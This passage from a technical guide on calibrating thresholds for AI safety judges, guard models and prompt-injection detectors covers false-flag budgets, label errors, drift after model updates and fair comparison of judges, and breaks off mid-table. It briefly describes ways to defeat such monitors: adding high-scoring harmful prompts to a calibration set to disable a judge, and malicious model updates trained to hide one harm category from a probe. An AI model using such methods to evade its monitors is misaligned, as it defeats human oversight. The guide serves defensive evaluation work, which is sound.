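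Calibration items can also be cleaner than the items the judge scores in use. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied LLM judges that compare an AI-written medical note with the transcript of the consultation. Their judge scores each note from 0 to 10, with low scores indicating that something is missing, and flags any note below 10. It flagged 6.2 percent of 112 complete notes on the benchmark, but 44.2 percent of the notes from three commercial products in which a checking panel had found no failure.

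A likely reason is that Fox and colleagues repaired each of the benchmark's complete notes against a list of facts from the transcript, a stricter standard than clinicians follow. Ordinary notes leave out minor details, so a judge that checks for omissions will find some. The judge became usable on the commercial notes only after Fox and colleagues set a new threshold on those notes. Evaluators of chat judges can make the same mistake by calibrating only on benign prompts that no reasonable person could object to.

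### Label errors

Harmful items mislabelled as benign raise the threshold, because they tend to score high and use up part of the false-flag budget. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 items labelled benign, of which 20 are really harmful. A 5 percent budget allows 50 flags. If 12 of those go to mislabelled items, the judge can flag only 38 of the 980 truly benign items, or 3.9 percent.

In general, if a share ε of the calibration set is mislabelled, the threshold settles where

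$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{false-flag rate}(t) + \varepsilon\times\text{recall}(t) = 0.05.$$

The next table shows the solutions to this equation for the invented judge from the discussion of sample size. Its benign and harmful scores are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 for benign items and 2 for harmful ones. The solutions ignore sampling error and assume that harmful items mislabelled as benign score like other harmful items.

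| Calibration items that are really harmful | Threshold | True false-flag rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 5.0% | 63.9% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 61.7% |
| 2% | 1.76 | 3.9% | 59.3% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.5% | 51.8% |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39.5% |

Label errors do more damage when the budget is small. Shire and Kim tested the worst case by taking the harmful prompts that a probe scored highest and adding them to a calibration set of 1,000 items. Ten such prompts used up the entire 1 percent budget and pushed the threshold above every benign prompt's score. The probes then caught between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 35 to 72 percent when the set was clean. Random label errors would do less harm, but anyone who can add items to a calibration set can disable the judge, so access to the set should be restricted.

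Wrongly leaving benign items out of the calibration set lowers the threshold. Labellers may call harmless items harmful, or drop borderline ones to keep the set tidy. Suppose this removes 30 of the highest-scoring items from a set of 1,000 benign ones. The budget then allows 48 flags on the remaining 970, but the resulting threshold would also flag the 30 missing items. The false-flag rate on the original set would be 78 in 1,000, or 7.8 percent.

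An evaluator doesn't have to recheck every label, because only high-scoring items affect the position of the threshold. The evaluator can sort the items labelled benign by score and review them from the highest down until they have confirmed one more benign item than the false-flag budget allows. In the example with 20 mislabelled items, that would take a little over 60 reviews instead of 1,000. The reviewer should follow the written definition of harm and not see the scores, since the scores may influence which items they count as the judge's mistakes. Benign test items need the same review, because a mislabelled harmful item there looks like a false flag.

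### Duplicates and overlap with training data

Duplicates between the calibration and test sets should always be removed, because they make the test partly repeat the calibration. Exact matching isn't enough when many items come from one template, because it misses near-duplicates. In part of their study, Shire and Kim put each group of near-duplicates entirely into one set.

Whether to remove duplicates within the calibration set depends on where they came from. Suppose one harmless prompt appears 60 times among 1,000 items and scores higher than the rest. A 5 percent false-flag budget then forces the threshold above that prompt's score. If the copies come from a single user's retries or a collection error, the evaluator should remove them. If 6 percent of live messages use that wording, the evaluator should keep them, because removing them would lower the threshold and the judge would falsely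 flag every such message.

Text from the judge's training data also makes a poor calibration set, because the judge has already learned to score it low. Checking only prompts for overlap can miss some of this text. Before fine-tuning a model on a collection of conversations, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose prompt appeared word for word in their own data. They later found 763 of their evaluation items in other turns of the remaining conversations, which they had not checked. If a judge's developer doesn't publish its training data, benign items written after the judge's release are the safest choice.

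### Language and length

An overall false-flag rate of 5 percent can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 90 percent of a service's benign messages are in English, with a false-flag rate of 4 percent, and 10 percent are in Thai, with a rate of 14 percent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5 percent. If Thai grows to 30 percent of the benign messages, the overall rate rises to 7 percent, even though the rate for each language stays the same.

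The evaluator should record the language of each calibration item and report the false-flag rate for each language with many items. A separate threshold for each language would even out these rates, but each threshold needs its own calibration set. Translated English prompts are a poor substitute for real messages because they lack the slang, spelling and mixed languages that people use.

The calibration items should also have the same range of lengths as live traffic, especially for judges that check a text window by window. A threshold set on one-line questions may not hold the target false-flag rate on pasted contracts or long conversations. The items should also be split and truncated the same way as live traffic.

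### When the judge changes

A threshold applies to only one version of the judge, including its prompt. In the study of seven vision-language models, each model judged every input under 15 prompt wordings that kept the task, labels and answer position the same. The standard deviation of an input's "unsafe" probability across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation came from simple paraphrase, since 87 percent of the variance was between prompts that allowed the same form of answer.

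The study didn't keep a threshold fixed while changing the wording of the judge's prompt, so it doesn't show how far the false-flag rate would move. It cites another benchmark, Safety-Flag, where paraphrasing the moderation policy changed false-flag rates by up to 48 percentage points. An evaluator should treat a judge with an edited prompt as a new judge and recalibrate its threshold.

Replacing the underlying model can have an equally large effect. Shire and Kim kept the probe and its 1 percent threshold fixed while they replaced the LLM whose activations the probe reads. They studied 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 test cases. They counted an update as damaging if the false-flag rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. Four of the cases show the range:

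| Update | New rate ÷ old rate, 1% budget | New rate ÷ old rate, 5% budget | Recall at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

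In the first case, the false-flag rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data.) The third case is more dangerous because the judge flags fewer prompts and no user complains, while it misses twice as many harmful prompts as before.

The update was damaging in 11 of the 18 cases at the 1 percent budget and in six at a 5 percent budget. Eight of the 11 damaging cases at 1 percent were in a group of nine, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, a larger change than most live services make. The other three were among nine updates to instruction-tuned models or steps in their training. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that small updates are safer.

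Fine-tuning for just 25 steps on safety data moved the false-flag rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from one training run. Moving the same Mistral model to a different type of GPU changed the rate by less than 1 percent.

AUROC does not detect this damage. A staleness test that triggers when AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 did not trigger in any of the 18 cases. Counting flags on stored benign prompts worked far better. Over 156 comparisons at different layers, it identified 94 percent of the damaging changes and cleared 89 percent of the harmless ones.

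The simplest repair Shire and Kim tried also worked best. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the nine cases where they tested this, the average false-flag rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall at the new threshold depended on the updated model. For the first Mistral update in the table, it was 35.1 percent, slightly lower than before the update. Keeping the old threshold after that update gave more than twice the recall, but with a 15 percent false-flag rate.

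Repairs that don't use a labelled benign set were less reliable. One method keeps the threshold at the same rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic. It worked when 1 percent of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5 percent, the false-flag rate fell to less than a third of its target and recall dropped to between 20 and 32 percent. Another method keeps the old threshold and maps the new model's activations back to the old ones. With ridge regression, a common type of map, the false-flag rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

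### A re-check procedure

An evaluator should set a new threshold after every known change to the judge, including changes to its prompt, chat template, underlying model or service version. Checking the old threshold would require rescoring the stored benign set anyway, so choosing a new one takes no more work. Changes in traffic are harder to notice, so the evaluator should check for them regularly.

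For that check, a sample of 1,000 benign items is a reasonable size with a 5 percent budget. If the true rate is still 5 percent, the judge should flag about 50. A practical trigger is 70 or more false flags, or 32 or fewer. The lower limit matters because a rate that has fallen leaves part of the budget unused and may mean lower recall. The table gives the chance of reaching the upper limit and compares it with a sample of 200, for which an equally cautious limit is 20:

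| True false-flag rate | 200 items, limit of 20 | 1,000 items, limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 7% | 7% | 52% |
| 8% | 18% | 89% |
| 10% | 53% | over 99% |

The smaller sample would miss a doubled false-flag rate almost half the time. With 1,000 items, the lower limit detects a fall to 2.5 percent about 93 percent of the time. If the true rate stays at 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly checks is about 8 percent, counting both limits.

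1. Store the text of at least 1,000 benign items with their scores, the threshold, the judge's prompt and the exact model or service version. Restrict who can edit them.
2. After a known change to the judge, rescore these items and choose a new threshold. Then measure recall again.
3. Every week, send 50 of the stored items to any judge that an outside company runs. If their scores differ by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the service has probably changed, and step 2 applies.
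4. Every month, and after a launch in a new country or a new product feature, draw a random sample of 1,000 recent messages and run the judge. Have a person label only the flagged ones. If about 1 percent of the traffic is harmful, the harmful messages that the judge missed hardly affect the calculation.
5. If the number of confirmed false flags reaches either limit, draw a second sample of 1,000. Review its labels from the highest score down, as described above, and set the new threshold on it. Test that threshold on separate items.
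6. At each check, also run XSTest's safe prompts and a fixed set of harmful items, ideally 50 to 100 for each important category of harm.

The harmful items in step 6 cover failures that benign ones can't reveal. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates that hid one category of harm from the probe while barely changing the overall false-flag rate. A secret set of 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category exposed all eight cases where the stronger version of the attack had cut detection of its target by at least 10 points, even after a threshold reset. They designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it, so it may work less well against someone who expects it.

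## One shared threshold or one for each judge

Comparisons of safety judges often apply one threshold, such as 0.5, to every judge. This can make the comparison unfair because each judge has its own scale, so a score that is rare for one may be common for another.

This example uses the invented judge A from the earlier worked example, with its ratings divided by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1, and two more invented judges, B and C. All three score the same 200 benign and 100 harmful items. B often gives high scores, and 24 benign items (12 percent) reach 0.8. C rarely gives high scores, and no benign items and only two harmful items reach 0.8. However, C gives 84 harmful items a score of at least 0.08, compared with only nine benign items.

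A score is stronger evidence of harm when harmful items reach it many times as often as benign items do. With B, 88 percent of harmful items and 12 percent of benign items score at least 0.8, a ratio of about 7. With C, 84 percent of harmful items and 4.5 percent of benign items score at least 0.08, a ratio of about 19. Reaching 0.08 with C is therefore stronger evidence of harm than reaching 0.8 with B.

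### Pooled and separate false-flag rates

Suppose the evaluator searches in steps of 0.1 for the lowest single threshold that keeps the three judges' pooled false-flag rate at or below 5 percent. The pooled rate is total false flags divided by 600, because each judge scores the same 200 benign items. At 0.7, A flags 4 of these items, B flags 28 and C flags none, for a pooled rate of 5.3 percent. At 0.8 the counts are 2, 24 and 0, or 4.3 percent, so the evaluator chooses 0.8.

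| Judge | False-flag rate at 0.8 | Recall at 0.8 | Own threshold | False-flag rate there | Recall there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 41% | 0.6 | 3.5% | 71% |
| B | 12% | 88% | 0.97 | 5% | 78% |
| C | 0% | 2% | 0.08 | 4.5% | 84% |
| All three | 4.3% | 44% | | 4.3% | 78% |

The pooled rate is within the budget, but B exceeds the budget more than twofold while A and C leave most or all of it unused. The shared threshold also reverses the ranking. By recall at 0.8 the order is B, A, C, and C looks useless. At their own thresholds the order is C, B, A. (C's six-point lead over B could be chance with 100 harmful items, but its rise from 2 to 84 percent could not.)

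Both arrangements produce 26 false flags. The judges make 131 of 300 possible correct flags with the shared threshold and 233 when each has its own.

A pooled limit also makes each judge's threshold depend on which other judges are in the comparison. If the evaluator adds a fourth judge that flags nothing, the pooled rate at 0.7 falls to 4 percent. The shared threshold can then drop to 0.7 or lower, where B flags at least 14 percent of benign items.

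When a service divides its traffic evenly among several judges, the pooled rate is the false-flag rate for the average benign message. Even so, users whose messages go to B would face a 12 percent rate.

### Keeping every judge within the budget

The evaluator could instead require a shared threshold at which each judge separately stays within 5 percent. Judge *j* is within the budget at its own lowest feasible threshold, $t_j^*$, and at every higher one. A shared threshold therefore works for all the judges only if it is at least as high as each of these, and the lowest one that qualifies is

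$$t_{\text{shared}} = \max_j t_j^*.$$

The shared threshold for judges A, B and C is 0.97, which is B's own threshold, so B still catches 78 percent of harmful items. A gives no scores between 0.9 and 1.0, so it flags only items with its top score and catches 9 percent. C catches at most 2 percent.

The judge with the highest benign scores thus sets the shared threshold, and adding judges can only raise it. One saturated judge is enough to make the comparison useless. For CLAM, the music detector described earlier, the only feasible threshold at a 5 percent false-flag rate was just above 1.0, where no judge with scores from 0 to 1 would flag anything.

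### How far thresholds differ in practice

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, measured the differences among six models that aren't safety judges but face the same problem. Each is a gate, a small model that decides at every pause in a conversation whether an assistant should offer its user a hint. A gate also turns a score between 0 and 1 into a decision, and a false alarm interrupts someone who needed no help. All six scored the same 28,058 pauses, about 12 percent of which called for a hint. These thresholds gave each false-alarm rate:

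| Gate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.545 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.565 | 0.370 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.115 | 0.060 |

The highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest at a 2 percent budget and 4.9 times at 5 percent. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 F1 points when Talukder and Haque ran it at another model's threshold.

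Four of the gates have similar thresholds at a 5 percent false-flag rate, so sharing one among them would do little harm, but an evaluator has to calibrate each gate to learn this. No fixed shift or multiplier converts one gate's thresholds into another's. For example, RoBERTa-large needs a lower threshold than Llama-3.2-1B at a 1 percent rate and a higher one at 10 percent. Knowing the architecture doesn't help much, because a second RoBERTa-large with different training needed a threshold of 0.720 at 5 percent, compared with 0.530 for the first.

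Safety judges differ at least as much when each outputs its more likely label, which amounts to a shared threshold of 0.5. In the July 2026 benchmark *Safety-Flag*, Hu compared six general-purpose LLMs and four guard models on items from seven safety datasets, about half of them benign. The guards' averages exclude one dataset, on everyday moral judgments, which guards are not meant to screen.

| Judge | Type | False-flag rate | Recall |
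|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose | 40.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose | 27.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General-purpose | 18.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 15.1% | 73.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 45.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 65.5% |
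| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 49.8% |

Only two of the ten judges have a benign false-flag rate of 5 percent or less. Llama-3.1-8B has the second-highest recall among the general-purpose models, but it flags nearly everything.

Hu also estimates each model's expected loss per item, which is the benign share of traffic times the false-flag rate, plus the harmful share times the miss rate times the weight of a miss relative to a false flag. If 5 percent of items are harmful and both errors are weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest loss, at 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. But a judge that flags nothing would have a loss of only 0.05. Both models flag far too much for this setting at the default threshold of 0.5, so the calculation can identify only the least unsuitable model at that threshold, not the best one for an operator who can change it. Hu released the models' scores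 for individual items, so an evaluator could repeat the comparison at a fixed false-flag rate without running the models again.

The same problem affects a study of judges that decide whether a jailbreak has worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four of them on 596 responses that human annotators had labelled. Gao reports precision and recall, and the published figures imply 270 harmful responses and 326 harmless ones, which gives these false-flag rates:

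| Judge | False-flag rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 16.0% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 12.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.6% | 5.9% |

Gao concludes that the dedicated classifier flags too much, that the prompted LLMs miss harm unpredictably, and that researchers should prefer the classifier. Part of the difference may come from applying the same 0.5 threshold to judges whose scores are distributed differently. A lower threshold would probably raise Qwen2.5-7B's recall, by an unknown amount, while raising the classifier's threshold to reach a 5 percent false-flag rate would reduce its recall. Gao used the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to attack the judges, and could have used the same scores to compare them at equal false-flag rates. Gao notes that the prompts were untuned, so their wording may also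 explain some of the missed harm.

Default thresholds are sometimes enough to settle a comparison at a fixed budget. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six tools that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, each with its published decision rule. One test set had 330 responses, 73 of which humans had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The published results imply that on this set JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers, had a false-flag rate of 3.9 percent and a recall of 92 percent, compared with 5.8 percent and 89 percent for StrongReject, which scores a response against a rubric.

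At a 5 percent budget, StrongReject would need a higher threshold, which could only lower its recall, so it can't overtake JADES on these items. But JADES leads by only two responses, 67 to 65, and new items could reverse that. Mu also replaced the LLM inside five of the tools with one shared model but kept the published thresholds, so the released versions may perform differently.

### Own thresholds and the benign rank

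The simplest remedy is to give each judge its own threshold, the lowest that keeps its benign false-flag rate within the budget. Researchers who test detectors of AI-written text have done this for some time. *RAID* (Dugan et al., 2024), a benchmark of such detectors, sets each detector's threshold to give a 5 percent false-positive rate on human-written text.

An evaluator may still want one cut-off for all judges, for instance on a dashboard that shows several of them. That cut-off can be set on the value *p* from the conformal correction, here called the benign rank, instead of on the raw score. The benign rank of an item is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of benign calibration items that the judge scores at least as high as that item. A raw score of 0.8 corresponds to a benign rank of 0.015 for A, 0.124 for B and 0.005 for C.

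With a shared cut-off of 0.05, A still flags items scoring 0.6 or higher, where the rank is 8/201, or 0.040. C still flags items scoring 0.08 or higher, where the rank is 10/201, or just under 0.050. B's threshold has to rise slightly, because ten benign items score at least 0.97 and the rank there is 11/201, or 0.055, which is over the cut-off. B therefore starts flagging just above its tenth-highest benign score. It flags at most nine benign items, and its recall may fall a little below 78 percent.

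A cut-off of 0.05 now limits every judge to an average false-flag rate of at most 5 percent. Changing the budget to 1 percent requires a cut-off of 0.01 but no new search.

Equal ranks don't mean equal probabilities of harm, because the calculation uses only benign items. At the 0.05 cut-off, judge A flags 71 percent of the harmful items and judge C flags 84 percent. With 200 benign items, every item that outscores all of them also gets the same rank, 1/201, which is the lowest possible. The evaluator should keep the raw scores as well, so that a moderator can see the most suspicious items first.

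### Probabilities as a common scale

Probability calibration offers another common scale, but it requires labelled harmful items as well as benign ones. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

by choosing the values of *a* and *b* that best explain the labels. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps instead, which can follow a curve of any increasing shape. Each flat step gives its items the same value, however, and the resulting ties can leave part of a false-flag budget unused.

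If the mapping is accurate, equal scores mean equal chances of harm for every judge. A shared cut-off then suits an evaluator who knows the cost of each error, because flagging an item is worthwhile once its probability exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false flag}}{\text{cost of a false flag} + \text{cost of a miss}}.$$

A shared cut-off doesn't equalise false-flag rates, even when the judges' probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, two such judges score a test set that is half harmful. Before calibration, benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful scores have the same spread, with a mean of 2 for the weaker judge and 3 for the stronger one. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, the weaker judge flags 16 percent of benign items and the stronger one 7 percent, whereas a fixed false-flag rate would hold both to the same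 limit.

A calibrated score also changes meaning with the share of harmful items. If the evaluator fits the calibration on data where one third of items are harmful and applies it to data where 1 percent are, an item scored 0.8 has only about a 7 percent chance of being harmful.

Temperature scaling can improve a judge's probabilities without correcting a badly placed threshold. Hu fitted a separate temperature for each general-purpose model, and the best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With these temperatures, an original score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama, so the same original score corresponded to very different degrees of certainty. The scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which never moves a score across 0.5, so Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85 percent of benign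 items at that threshold.

### Linear equating

Exam boards have a similar problem when some examiners mark more harshly than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied this problem in 12 LLMs that graded 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 models' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the differences in harshness.

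Linear equating corrects for harshness by shifting and stretching a judge's scores until their mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of a reference:

$$s' = \mu_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_j}(s-\mu_j).$$

Sunkavalli tested several corrections on essays held back from the fitting, using 100 human-scored essays to fit each one. These tests were not part of the study's registered plan. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), averaged over the judges:

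| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 190.7 |
| Constant shift | 160.4 |
| Linear equating | 154.2 |
| Equipercentile equating | 177.5 |

Equipercentile equating maps each score to the reference score with the same percentile, and Sunkavalli attributes its weaker result to overfitting. None of the methods could fix disagreements about individual essays. Taking the human scores as correct, one harsh judge, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before equating. After linear equating, it still wrongly passed or failed 26 percent.

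A more basic weakness of linear equating is that it matches the average and spread of the scores, while the false-flag rate depends on the highest benign scores. Suppose three judges' benign scores all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after equating. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5 percent of benign items for a judge whose scores follow a normal distribution, 2.5 percent for one whose scores are spread evenly over a range, and 7.1 percent for one whose scores have a long exponential tail. The evaluator would still need to count the benign items above the threshold for each judge.

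### Equal overall flag rates

When benign labels are unavailable, an evaluator can have every judge flag the same share of all items. Yue and Vance (2026) did this in *"You" Is Not Toxic* for LLMs that label news comments as toxic. Human raters had called 7.6 percent of the comments toxic. Without a fixed share, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27 percent and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57 percent. Yue and Vance therefore also ranked the comments by each model's score and flagged only as many as the raters had.

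This removes the largest differences but doesn't equalise false-flag rates. With π as the share of harmful items,

$$\text{overall flag rate} = \pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-flag rate}.$$

If 7.6 percent of comments are toxic and two judges each flag 7.6 percent of comments, a judge with 40 percent recall has a false-flag rate of 4.9 percent, and a judge with 70 percent recall has a false-flag rate of 2.5 percent. When judges flag the same share of comments, the weaker judge therefore has a higher false-flag rate.

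The method works better when harm is rare. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful and each judge flags 5 percent of all traffic, every judge's false-flag rate lies between 4.0 and 5.1 percent, whatever its recall. That range is narrow enough for a rough comparison on unlabelled traffic, if the evaluator has good reason to believe harm is that rare.

Equal overall rates can also hide errors that the judges share. All seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged non-toxic comments that addressed someone directly, even when their overall flag rates matched the raters'. Depending on the model, they flagged comments with four or more words such as "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Giving each judge its own threshold would not remove this bias either, so the evaluator still has to compare false-flag rates between kinds of benign text.

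### The case for default thresholds

Results at default thresholds show what most customers will get. A customer who installs a guard model and uses its verdicts does not benefit from recall that appears only after someone collects benign items and moves the threshold. Using defaults also prevents the evaluator from favouring a preferred judge by trying several thresholds and reporting the best one. Judges that return only a verdict can be tested only at their default.

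These are reasons to test each judge at its own default, not to give every judge the same threshold. Mu used 0.25 for JADES because the JADES developers had published that threshold. Running JADES at 0.5 for consistency with another tool would not have shown the results its users get or what it can achieve at a fixed false-flag rate.

General-purpose LLMs have no real default, because the prompt affects how often they flag. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. The swap lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-flag rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 97 to 33 percent and raised OLMo-2-7B's on the moral-judgment dataset from 3 to 73 percent. Customers who write their own prompts shouldn't expect the rates Hu measured.

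Favouritism is less of a worry when thresholds come from a fixed rule. If the evaluator states the allowed false-flag rate in advance and applies the same search to every judge, using separate calibration items, they have little room to choose thresholds that favour one judge.

An evaluator can also report each judge's false-flag rate and recall at its default threshold, along with its recall at the threshold that meets the 5 percent false-flag budget. A customer whose judge flags too much by default can keep it and raise the threshold if its recall at 5 percent is good, but otherwise needs a different judge.

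### One judge on several datasets

Using one judge's threshold on several datasets is different from sharing a threshold between judges, and it is usually the right choice. A live judge screens mixed traffic, with no label to show which benchmark a message resembles. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would rely on information that isn't available in use.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, tested a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks in this way, using one threshold for 12,111 items from 16 public datasets. Both give Constellation Network email addresses, and the company announces the detector as its own product in *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results, but their report doesn't declare it.

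They set the threshold to keep the pooled false-flag rate at most 1 percent. At that threshold, the detector flagged 1.0 percent of benign items overall, but 1.4 percent of the benign WildGuard prompts and 2.7 percent of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke false flags. Pooling hides these differences between datasets, as it hides differences between judges. The remedy here is to keep the single threshold and report the rate for each dataset.

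The differences can be much larger than Gate AI's. Hu found that OLMo-2-7B, using the same prompt and the same threshold of 0.5, flagged 1 percent of benign items from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and 41 percent of those from Aegis, a set of user prompts and conversations.

Goehausen and Sousa describe the choice of Gate AI's threshold inconsistently. In one passage they choose it using the same predictions behind the headline results, but in another they report using separate validation data. If the first account is correct, the 1.0 percent rate is not an independent test of the threshold.

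They also trained the detector five times, on different parts of the same data, and each time found the threshold with the highest F1. That threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although the F1 stayed between 98.5 and 98.7 percent. A threshold chosen for one training run may therefore give a quite different false-flag rate in another.

The comparisons with rival products are less reliable than the single-threshold results. To make them, Goehausen and Sousa moved Gate AI's threshold on each dataset to match the rival's published false-flag rate. They set these thresholds using the test items, which they acknowledge slightly inflates Gate AI's score. For rivals other than Lakera Guard, their table includes a matched result only where moving the threshold improved Gate AI's figure. Lakera Guard had no published false-flag rate on three datasets, so Goehausen and Sousa ran Gate AI at a 1 percent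 false-flag rate there without knowing whether Lakera Guard's rate was the same.

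## Comparing and combining judges at the same budget

To compare judges at the same budget, the evaluator runs each one on the same test items at its own frozen threshold and reports recall beside the realised false-flag rate. Recall alone can mislead because the false-flag rate at a frozen threshold may exceed the budget on new items, as it did for the email classifier in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. If a judge's realised rate is 9 percent, above the budget, its recall is probably higher than it would be within the budget. The evaluator shouldn't correct this by moving the threshold after seeing the test results.

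Judges sometimes time out, refuse or return an error, which leaves an item without a score. Dropping these items favours a judge that fails on hard items. If the hypothetical judge A flags 71 of 100 harmful items and returns no score for another six, its recall is 71 percent in a service that lets unscored items through and 77 percent in one that blocks them. A service that blocks them must also count unscored benign items as false flags in calibration and testing.

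### Intervals for the difference between two judges

Two judges tested on the same items tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so the evaluator should calculate an interval directly for the difference in recall. Suppose judges B and C flag 78 and 84 of the same 100 harmful items. Both flag 75 of them, B alone flags 3, and C alone flags 9. With the thresholds held fixed, the difference of 6 points has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Treating the results as separate samples would give 5.5 points.

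The thresholds also vary from one calibration set to the next. If the earlier invented judge with normally distributed scores is calibrated on 200 benign items and tested on 100 harmful ones, the choice of calibration items and the choice of harmful items each make its recall vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, or about 7 points together. An interval that leaves out the variation from calibration items would be about two thirds as wide as it should be.

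A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, can include both sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, redraws calibration and test items separately, and uses the same redrawn test items for both models in a comparison. Adapted to safety judges, the procedure is:

1. Draw as many benign calibration items as the original set contains, with replacement, and find each judge's threshold again by the same rule.
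2. Draw benign and harmful test items in the same way, keeping the two groups separate. Use the same draws for every judge.
3. Apply the new thresholds and record the differences in recall and in realised false-flag rate.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the interval.

Resampling should keep related items together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to decide whether two reviewers made similar points, resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments. For chat data, the equivalent is to resample users or conversations.

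The procedure estimates how the judges would compare if someone repeated the calibration. To compare two thresholds already in use, an operator would skip step 1. With 200 benign items, the interval is rather approximate because redrawing duplicates some items and creates ties that the original set didn't have.

### Judges that land at 3.5 and 5 percent

Tied scores keep judge A at a false-flag rate of 3.5 percent, where its recall is 71 percent, while judge B uses the full 5 percent budget and has 78 percent recall. Some of B's lead may come from its higher false-flag rate. The evaluator can check by also measuring B's recall at a 3.5 percent budget. If B's recall there were 73 percent, its lead would shrink from seven points to two.

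At a 5 percent budget, A's coarse scores are a real disadvantage, because the closest A can get without going over is 3.5 percent, and the customer can't use the remaining 1.5 points. Comparing the judges at 3.5 percent shows how well each separates harmful items from benign ones at a rate both can reach. The main result should be the comparison at the stated budget of 5 percent, with the 3.5 percent comparison reported beside it.

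Evaluators can report interpolated recall as a third figure, which for judge A is 76.4 percent at a 5 percent false-flag rate, if they state that it assumes tied items are flagged at random. No adjustment is needed when one judge has both fewer false flags and higher recall, as judge C does compared with B, with a 4.5 percent false-flag rate and 84 percent recall.

### A better AUROC with lower recall

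*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* contains a clear case of the AUROC favouring the wrong detector. Akinrele and Gowda, who wrote it, trained detectors on a few hundred prompts and tested them on three other collections. The hardest has 339 prompt injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject that use the vocabulary of attacks. The results below are averages over three versions of the training data:

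| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
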